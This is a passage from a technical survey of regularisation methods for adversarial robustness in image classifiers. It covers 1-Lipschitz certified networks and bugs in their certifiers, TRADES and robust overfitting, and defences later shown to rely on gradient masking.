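*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made this fast enough for very large networks. Learning rates in such networks are small, so the exponent is a small matrix A and the first few terms of the series suffice. When the norm of A is below 0.05, *LipNeXt* uses I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so one update stretches a vector by less than one part in a million. These errors add up over thousands of updates, so the optimiser resets all singular values to exactly 1 once per epoch.

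According to Brau and colleagues, no known update of this type acts directly on convolution filters, so LipNeXt drops convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about a single filter on a single channel with wrap-around edges. They state that such a filter preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. They state this for every filter size, but it fails for filters as large as the image. For example, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves distances on a ring of four pixels. The theorem does hold for filters up to about half the image's width. Every shifted copy of a distance-preserving filter must be perpendicular to the original. If such a filter had more than one nonzero entry, shifting it to place the first on top of the last would leave a single nonzero product in the dot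 product, so the two copies would not be perpendicular.

A LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in the four directions, and mixes them again. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.0% with the shifts and 62.2% without them. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

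### Losses that enlarge the certified radius

With L fixed at 1, training can no longer lower the loss by scaling up the logits, so a larger logit margin means a larger certified radius. Ordinary cross-entropy still tends to leave the radii small. How much it enlarges them depends on the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. In a two-class network with a logit margin of 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.018, so a larger margin would barely lower the loss. At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.51. *LiST* treats this as a choice of L, since dividing the logits by a number divides the Lipschitz constant by the same number. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

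Tsuzuku and colleagues build the certificate into the loss. Their method in effect subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. In the earlier example, with logits of 0.9 and 0.5 and ε = 72/255, this lowers the correct logit to about 0.5, so the loss is computed as if the two classes were nearly tied. If L can vary, lowering it also lowers the loss, so the Lipschitz constant acts as a penalty inside the cross-entropy, like the norm of the weights in Goodfellow's formula for linear models.

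GloRo, the method in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, adds an extra class for "not certified". Its logit is the highest rival logit plus √2·L·ε, and training applies cross-entropy to all the classes, including this one. At ε = 72/255 the extra logit in the example is 0.899, just below the predicted class's 0.9, so the network certifies the image. At 108/255 the extra logit is 1.099, which is now the highest, so the network does not certify it. In practice GloRo replaces √2·L with a separate bound for each pair of classes. Each bound is the product of the earlier layers' bounds and the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. That length is never more than √2 times the last layer's own bound.

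A simpler idea is to subtract γ·m from the cross-entropy whenever m is positive, which rewards a large logit margin directly. Lai and colleagues found that the gradient of this reward jumps at m = 0, where an image changes from misclassified to correctly classified, and can dominate the gradient of the cross-entropy. The reward also encourages further increases in large margins as strongly as in small ones. They argue that this is wasteful in a 1-Lipschitz network, whose limited capacity prevents it from giving every training image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss weakens the pressure to increase an image's margin as the margin grows, so training concentrates on images whose certificates are still too small.

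### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

In principle, a classifier can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. For any decision boundary between two classes, we can define a score equal to the distance to the boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. This score is 1-Lipschitz, makes the same predictions as the original classifier, and gives a certified radius exactly equal to the margin. The difficulty is finding a network that represents such a function.

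Limiting each layer's largest singular value to 1 restricts the functions a ReLU network can represent. The absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer copies x into two units with opposite signs, the second adds their outputs, and each layer has a largest singular value of √2. Reducing both values to 1 turns the output into |x|/2, which halves the logit margin. Cem Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers cannot represent |x|, and that networks that sort groups of activations, as MaxMin does, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

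That second result applies to layers constrained in the ℓ∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm, which most certificates use. They also cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate every such function even with ReLU. Both theorems cover networks with a single output. It is still unknown whether a similar result holds for image classifiers, which output many logits. Even if one does, it would not show that training finds the right function.

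### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compared certified networks trained without generated images. Of these, the earlier LiResNet comes closest to explicit regularisation. It estimates each block's Lipschitz constant with the power method and penalises the product of these constants. AOL uses layers that are only approximately orthogonal.

| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
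|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LiResNet is within one percentage point of BRONet in every column, so a penalty on the layer bounds can work almost as well as exact orthogonality. The larger LipNeXt has better clean accuracy than the smaller one but certifies fewer images at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Training with generated images raises the best LipNeXt result to 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

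The ImageNet comparison uses two radii, and LipNeXt has a separately trained network for each.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
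| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has no convolutions, which allowed it to grow to one and two billion parameters. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers at high precision, while LipNeXt needs only shifts and matrix products, which run well at low precision. The one-billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 for a BRONet less than a tenth of its size. But the gains are modest. The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, and the share of images it certifies at 36/255 is only 3.6 points higher. Its clean accuracy of 57.0% is 19 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

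The radii are also very small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, alters each by 0.65/255, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. A change of length ε = 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, also alters each value by less than that step. An attacker who may change every value of that photograph by 4/255 can make a change of length 6.1. Adversarial training gave a ResNet-50 about 35% robust accuracy at that setting, although without proof. These certificates are therefore far from a substitute for adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks of the usual size.

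### When the certificate is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo. The most serious was a bug in the computation of L for layers with small weights. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged but made the code's value for L very small. GloRo's certifier then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues constructed adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

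The second flaw was that the test on the logits certified any image whose logits were all equal, at every ε. Such an image lies on the decision boundary, and an attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The third flaw was that rounding could make the computed L zero when the weights were extremely small.

Another problem is that the power method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large. This also affects certificates for networks such as LiResNet if they rely on the training estimate. Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value from above, so stopping early gives a smaller but valid certified radius. It repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the singular values, and then takes the matching root of the Frobenius norm. For singular values of 2 and 1, the estimate starts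 at √5 ≈ 2.236 and falls to 2.031 after one round and 2.001 after two.

Tobler and colleagues built a certifier on Gram iteration and proved its code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, it certified 95.74% of test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. On CIFAR-10 it certified 35.95% at ε = 0.141, 0.22 points lower than the original code. The original code was therefore nearly right for networks trained in good faith, and the danger comes from weights or images designed to deceive the certifier. The verified version handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 57.7%, and computing the bounds took hours.

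Mistakes can also invalidate a certificate. Boissin and colleagues tested the layers in their library and found that a published activation described as 1-Lipschitz was √2-Lipschitz. In a network that applies it ten times, the true constant could be 32 times the assumed one. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits, so whether its assumed constant of 1 holds depends on rounding throughout the network as well as in the certifier.

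It is therefore safer to recompute L from the final weights, at high precision and with a method that never underestimates it, than to rely on the value used in training. Attacking the certified images is a useful second check, because a single adversarial example inside a certified radius proves the certificate is wrong.

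## Combining a regulariser with adversarial training

No penalty that avoids running an attack during training has matched well-tuned adversarial training under AutoAttack at the usual attack sizes. Most robust classifiers therefore train on adversarial examples and add a regulariser. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Under a 20-step PGD attack, a network trained with only a gradient penalty had 0% accuracy, and one trained to give similar outputs for clean and randomly perturbed images had 0.15%. Their own method, TRADES, which penalises the difference between the outputs on clean and adversarial images, reached 56.61%. The comparison is unfair to the gradient penalty, whose weight was probably far too small, since that network's clean accuracy of 95.34%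 was as high as an ordinary network's.

### Natural error and boundary error

TRADES starts from a way of splitting up the robust error, which is the share of images that an attacker can get the network to misclassify:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the decision boundary. If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 clean images and an attacker can flip 30 of the others, the natural error is 15%, the boundary error is 30% and the robust error, their sum, is 45%.

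Gradient descent cannot reduce these errors directly, because they are counts and a tiny change to the weights usually leaves them the same. In a two-class network whose score f has the sign of the predicted class, an attacker can change the prediction if some x′ within ε of x has f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. The hinge function φ(z) = max(1 − z, 0) is at least 1 whenever z ≤ 0. For any positive β, the average over all images of

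max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( β·f(x)f(x′) )

is therefore at least as large as the boundary error, and gradient descent can lower it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution.

For more than two classes they switched to a loss without such a proof:

L = CE(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ).

Here p(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero only if the two vectors are equal. The first term stands in for the natural error and the second for the boundary error.

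PGD carries out the inner maximisation, with the divergence in place of the cross-entropy. At the clean image, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The algorithm therefore first adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001, then takes ten steps of size 0.007. The second term does not use the label y, so it also works on unlabelled images. Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method, also compares outputs on clean and adversarial images, but it uses the squared distance between logits or a similar measure, and its attack maximises the ordinary loss.

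### The loss for one image

The table works out the loss for two made-up images in a three-class problem. The first class is correct for both.

| Quantity | Correctly classified image | Misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, clean | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| Probabilities, adversarial | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.77, 0.08 |
| Cross-entropy, clean | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Divergence | 0.194 | 0.013 |
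| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.417 | 1.623 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.388 | 1.688 |
| Adversarial training loss | 0.693 | 1.897 |

For the first image, the divergence is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.15·ln(0.15/0.4) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.1) = 0.194. Raising β from 1 to 6 more than triples the loss on this image but adds only 4% to the loss on the second. This matches the split of the robust error, since the second image already counts as a natural error and making its prediction more stable would not reduce that error.

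MART, a later variant, multiplies the divergence by one minus the clean probability of the correct class, so that training concentrates on images like the second one. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested MART and TRADES on a 34-layer wide residual network. MART was more accurate than TRADES under 20 PGD steps (58.56% against 56.33%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (51.10% against 53.08%).

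### Choosing β

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20 PGD steps.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 1 to 2 adds 3.5 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2, so a β above 4 makes sense only if clean accuracy matters little. On the wide network, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, and β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%.

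The divergence may work better on problems with few classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that when there are many classes, those with near-zero probability make up most of the TRADES penalty, although they hardly matter for the prediction. Recent reruns give this some support. With an 18-layer network, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found TRADES 0.9 points ahead of adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but about half a point behind on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With a wider network, however, TRADES was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 and level on TinyImageNet.

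### Robust overfitting

Part of TRADES's original lead was unrelated to its loss. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust test accuracy peaks soon after the learning rate is first reduced and then falls, while robust training accuracy keeps rising. They call this robust overfitting. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of one-step training, and it also occurs with strong attacks.

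| Dataset | ε in the ℓ∞ norm | Best PGD accuracy during training | PGD accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Ordinary training seldom behaves like this, and practitioners normally train for as long as they can. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changes in network size helped, although larger networks were more robust at every stage.

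TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The published result of 56.6% came from an earlier checkpoint. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, with the same architecture and 20-step attack. When Wu and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint under AutoAttack, however, TRADES had half a percentage point more robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, but 1.4 points less clean accuracy.

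The obvious remedies for overfitting did not beat early stopping. On an 18-layer network, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the best version of the network. That version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the version chosen by its test result. They then tuned four other methods and trained a network to the end with each, including cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images.

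| Method | Best PGD accuracy during training | PGD accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The first four methods gained at most about half a point, even when combined with early stopping. Only additional images made a large difference, but accuracy still varied so much between epochs that early stopping was necessary.

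### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation was the first added term to improve clearly on early stopping. Wu and colleagues noticed that as robust overfitting set in, the adversarial loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. They therefore penalise this sensitivity. If ρ(w) is the adversarial loss at weights w, they minimise

ρ(w) + [ ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) ] = ρ(w + v),

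where v is the change to the weights that raises the loss most. In each layer, v may be at most a fraction γ as long as the layer's own weights. The limit is relative because the weights of a ReLU layer, like distances in a hidden layer, have no fixed scale. Each update works as follows:

1. Run ten PGD steps to find adversarial examples for the batch.
2. Take one step in the weights that increases the loss on these examples, and limit its length in each layer.
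3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights.
4. Undo the perturbation and update the original weights with this gradient.

This adds about 8% to the training time. Random changes to the weights do not work as a substitute, because they had to be more than a hundred times as large before they flattened the loss at all, and at that size they disrupted training.

With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at the end of adversarial training was 44.44% without the perturbation and 54.73% with it. On CIFAR-100, the perturbation reduced the drop between the best epoch and the last from 6.4 points to 0.4. It also raised the best accuracy from 27.22% to 30.71%, so it does more than replace early stopping. A γ between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well, but 0.02 made the weights so hard to train that robustness fell even on the training images.

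### Hard training images

Another explanation for robust overfitting is that the network memorises images it cannot learn in any other way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rank the training images by how often the network gets them wrong during training. (The paper's survey of earlier research cites nothing later than 2022, so the work is probably several years older than its date.)

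An attack raises the probability of the wrong class more for hard images than for easy ones. Suppose a two-class network gives a hard image a score of 1 and an easy image a score of 5, and the attack lowers both scores by 1. The probability of the wrong class rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard image, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for the easy one.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained adversarially on all the images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest. When the network was trained without these images, its robust accuracy on them was about 0%, as one would expect if it had only memorised their labels. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, nearly as much as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same 10,000 hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

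Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Label smoothing is a gentler alternative that lowers the correct class's target probability from 1 and spreads the remainder over all classes. Smoothing the labels of only the hard images raised robustness about as much as removing them and lowered clean accuracy only marginally, but smoothing the labels of the easy images reduced robustness. Lee and colleagues therefore smooth each image's label in proportion to its difficulty. This adds almost no computation if the difficulty scores come from the same training run, but computing them beforehand takes a whole extra run.

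### Probability gaps and consistency

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reward a large gap between the probability of the correct class y and those of the other classes on the adversarial example. With C classes, the training loss is reduced by a constant times

√( Σₖ (pₖ − p_y)² / (C − 1) ).

For the adversarial probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in the earlier example, this is √((0.01 + 0.16)/2) = 0.29. The reward applies only if the network classifies the adversarial example correctly, because otherwise it could lower the correct class's probability even further. It uses probabilities that training has already computed, so it needs no further pass through the network.

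Doubling the logits in the example would raise the reward from 0.29 to 0.43 without moving the decision boundary, so results under weaker attacks should be interpreted cautiously. On the wide network, the regularisation term raised accuracy by 2.5 points under a 20-step attack on the logit margin, but by 1.7 points under AutoAttack. The 1.7-point gain is still much larger than the variation between runs.

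Consistency terms compare two randomly cropped or otherwise altered versions of the same image. Cons-AT attacks both versions and penalises differences between the network's predictions for the two adversarial examples. Wang, Ye and colleagues blend the two adversarial examples and require the prediction for the blend to match the predictions for the two clean versions, blended in the same proportions. They also use weaker attacks on training images close to the decision boundary, after finding that the attack strength on those images hardly affected robustness but did affect clean accuracy. Both methods need two adversarial examples per image, which roughly doubles the computation per epoch.

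The next table collects results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. WRN stands for a wide residual network, followed by its depth.

| Added term | Base method and network | Clean: without | Clean: with | AutoAttack: without | AutoAttack: with | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | Adversarial training, WRN-34 | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% | About 8% |
| Weight perturbation | TRADES, WRN-34 | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% | About 8% |
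| Probability gap | Adversarial training, WRN-34 | 86.23% | 86.11% | 51.92% | 53.57% | Almost none |
| Probability gap | TRADES, WRN-34 | 84.70% | 85.37% | 53.07% | 54.21% | Almost none |
| Cons-AT | Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.42% | 46.74% | 47.72% | About double |
| Cons-AT | Adversarial training, WRN-28 | 87.49% | 86.90% | 50.96% | 50.83% | About double |
| Blended consistency, weaker attacks | Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% | About double |
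| Blended consistency, weaker attacks | Adversarial training, WRN-28 | 87.49% | 87.54% | 50.96% | 51.76% | About double |

Combining weight perturbation with TRADES gives the largest gain and has little downside. Fakorede and colleagues report that adding their probability-gap term to this combination gains only about 0.7 points more, reaching 56.82%. The term helped more on CIFAR-100, where it raised the accuracy of an 18-layer TRADES network from 24.65% to 26.45% under AutoAttack and from 56.96% to 60.68% on clean images. Cons-AT helped the small network on CIFAR-10 but not the wide one. Liu and Chan found that the advantage of their margin penalty shrank when training used adversarial examples.

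### What to tune first

Baselines vary about as much as these methods gain. For plain adversarial training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, Fakorede and colleagues report 47.95% under AutoAttack and Wang, Ye and colleagues 46.74%. The difference of 1.2 points is larger than the gain from Cons-AT, so a new term can look useful simply because the baseline was poorly tuned. A sensible order is:

1. Tune plain adversarial training, including the learning-rate schedule, weight decay, batch size and activation.
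2. Hold out about 1,000 training images, attack them after every epoch and keep the version of the network that resists best.
3. Average the weights over many updates.
4. Only then add a regulariser, and search over its weight with everything else fixed, including zero as one of the values.

A regulariser should have to improve on a baseline that already includes weight averaging, because averaging needs no further gradients. In results that Wang, Ye and colleagues assembled for an 18-layer network, partly from other papers, weight averaging alone had 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 81.11% and 50.09% for weight perturbation. On CIFAR-100, averaging was ahead on both measures.

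PGD is good enough for choosing between epochs, but the final comparison needs AutoAttack and at least three runs. The standard deviation between runs is typically 0.1 to 0.4 points, so a single run cannot establish a gain of half a point.

### Large amounts of generated data

If robust overfitting comes from having too few images, a generative model can supply more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used TRADES to train a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 plus images from a diffusion model. Each epoch used 50,000 images regardless of how many were available, so the training time stayed the same. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

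| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 or more generated images, robust overfitting practically disappears. A million images add nine points to robust accuracy at the best epoch, about three times the largest gain in the table of added terms, and raise clean accuracy from 84.55% to 91.13%. But the fixed training time doesn't include generating the images, and the million were the best-scoring fifth of five million. Image quality also matters, since with only five sampling steps per image, the images were much less realistic and robust accuracy was 57.78%.

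Regularisers help less when combined with adversarial training. Raising β from 2 to 5 improved accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.32% to 63.35%, but β = 8 was slightly worse than β = 5. Label smoothing of 0.1 added half a point. Cutout and four more elaborate image augmentations did not improve on simple cropping and flipping.

The evidence on weight perturbation points the same way. When Wu and colleagues applied it to a method that trains on additional unlabelled images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 59.53% to 60.05%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. This would be expected if the perturbation works mainly by preventing overfitting. However, this is only one comparison, and the additional images were real, not generated.

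With enough data, longer training also becomes useful again, so a fair comparison has to account for training time. Using 20 million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.69% to 65.66% by training for 800 epochs instead of 400, and to 67.31% with 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the epochs made the network worse. A consistency term that doubles the computation per epoch would therefore have to gain more than two points in this setting to beat training for twice as long, and none of the consistency results on CIFAR-10 comes close to that.

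## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so a regulariser can raise the measured figure by making adversarial examples harder to find, without enlarging any margin. This is called gradient masking, and several penalties that researchers once reported as strong defences did little more than produce it.

### How a penalty can stall an attack

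PGD needs a gradient that leads towards an error. An overconfident network can have logits so large that this gradient rounds to zero. A penalty that acts only at the training images can flatten the loss there and leave it steep a short distance away. Training can also make the loss bumpy, so that the gradient leads to a small local peak instead of across the decision boundary.

Suppose that the logit margin at a distance t from an image, along some direction, is

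m(t) = 1 − 50t + 0.2·sin(1000t).

Without the sine term, the boundary would be 0.02 away, within an ε of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, and the gradient would lead to it. With the sine term, the slope at the image is +150 instead of −50, so an attacker who follows the gradient in small steps moves the wrong way and stalls at a logit margin of about 0.87. The boundary is now 0.017 away, so the sine term has defeated the attack while making the network slightly less robust. Larger steps or random starting points would expose the weakness.

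### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known case is a penalty from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give an image and its adversarial version the same label, but not that the two are versions of one picture. Kannan and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the difference between their logits:

J + λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖₂²,

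where J is the adversarial training loss on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, f(x) the vector of logits, x̃ᵢ the adversarial version of image xᵢ, and n the number of images.

They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, using 53 graphics cards for about six days, and tested it at ε = 16/255. The attacks were targeted, so the attacker had to make the network predict a particular wrong class. Adversarial training alone gave 3.9% accuracy under attack, and adding the penalty raised this to 27.9%, with a clean accuracy of 72%. None of the attacks took more than ten steps.

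Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of steps in the team's evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran a targeted PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. The network predicted the attack's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of the images and classified 0.6% correctly. Under an untargeted attack, which may produce any wrong class, it classified 0.1% correctly.

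Kannan's team acknowledged the result but said the published figures came from different, unreleased networks, so the refutation covers only the released network. But a ten-step attack is too weak to support the original claim for any network.

Engstrom and colleagues found signs of possible masking when they plotted the loss around test images. The loss was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network and unusually low close to the image. PGD also needed more steps to converge, though it eventually succeeded. Another common check showed no sign of masking, since accuracy was 46.7% on adversarial examples made on a different network, well above the 27.9% under direct attack.

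Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two departures from standard adversarial training. The objective includes the loss on clean images, and the adversarial examples in training are targeted. The clean loss is unlikely to be the main problem, since TRADES has one too and keeps about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The targeted examples are a more likely cause. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues confirmed in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that adversarial training gives more robustness with untargeted examples than with targeted ones.

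Mosbach and colleagues also tested whether the penalty adds anything to adversarial training. Under their strongest attack, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were adversarial, but lowered it from 6.7% to 6.4% when all of them were. On TinyImageNet, with all images adversarial, it raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. They could not rule out that even the gains came from a distorted loss.

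### Logit squeezing and label smoothing

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two penalties that need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under a PGD attack on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

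There was little reason to expect either penalty to produce real robustness, because dividing all logits by a constant lowers both penalties without moving any decision boundary. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own models with these penalties, since no official ones were available, and attacked them at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The default attack takes 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The stronger attack takes 200 larger steps on MNIST, with up to 10,000 random starts, and 400 larger steps on CIFAR-10, with up to 100 random starts.

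| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | More and larger steps | Many starts as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
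| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Under the default attack on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appears to beat adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy, but it loses almost all of its robustness under the strongest attack. For some images, PGD found an error only from a good starting point, which is why thousands of starts made such a difference on MNIST.

Label smoothing that moves a target probability of δ from the correct class to the wrong ones, in equal shares, is exactly the same as adding an explicit penalty to the cross-entropy:

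cross-entropy + δ · (correct logit − average wrong logit).

With ten classes and δ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by ln 81 ≈ 4.4. The penalty thus sets the logit margin at the training image but does not limit how quickly that margin shrinks as the pixels change.

Early results were nevertheless encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing brings the gradients of different logits closer together, which helps at least against gradient-based attacks. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that the two methods can surpass adversarial training in robustness and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

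In a transfer test in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), however, adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled a heavily smoothed network but not two adversarially trained ones. Attacks using the smoothed network's own gradient had missed adversarial examples that attacks using another network's gradient found. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately builds a network with masked gradients by combining label smoothing with one-step training and larger random starts. These results do not rule out light smoothing within adversarial training, where it has added about half a point under AutoAttack.

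### Seven of nine defences

Masking was also common in defences other than logit penalties. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that follows from the design of the defence. Some used operations without a useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran long computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They found no obfuscation in Mądry's adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

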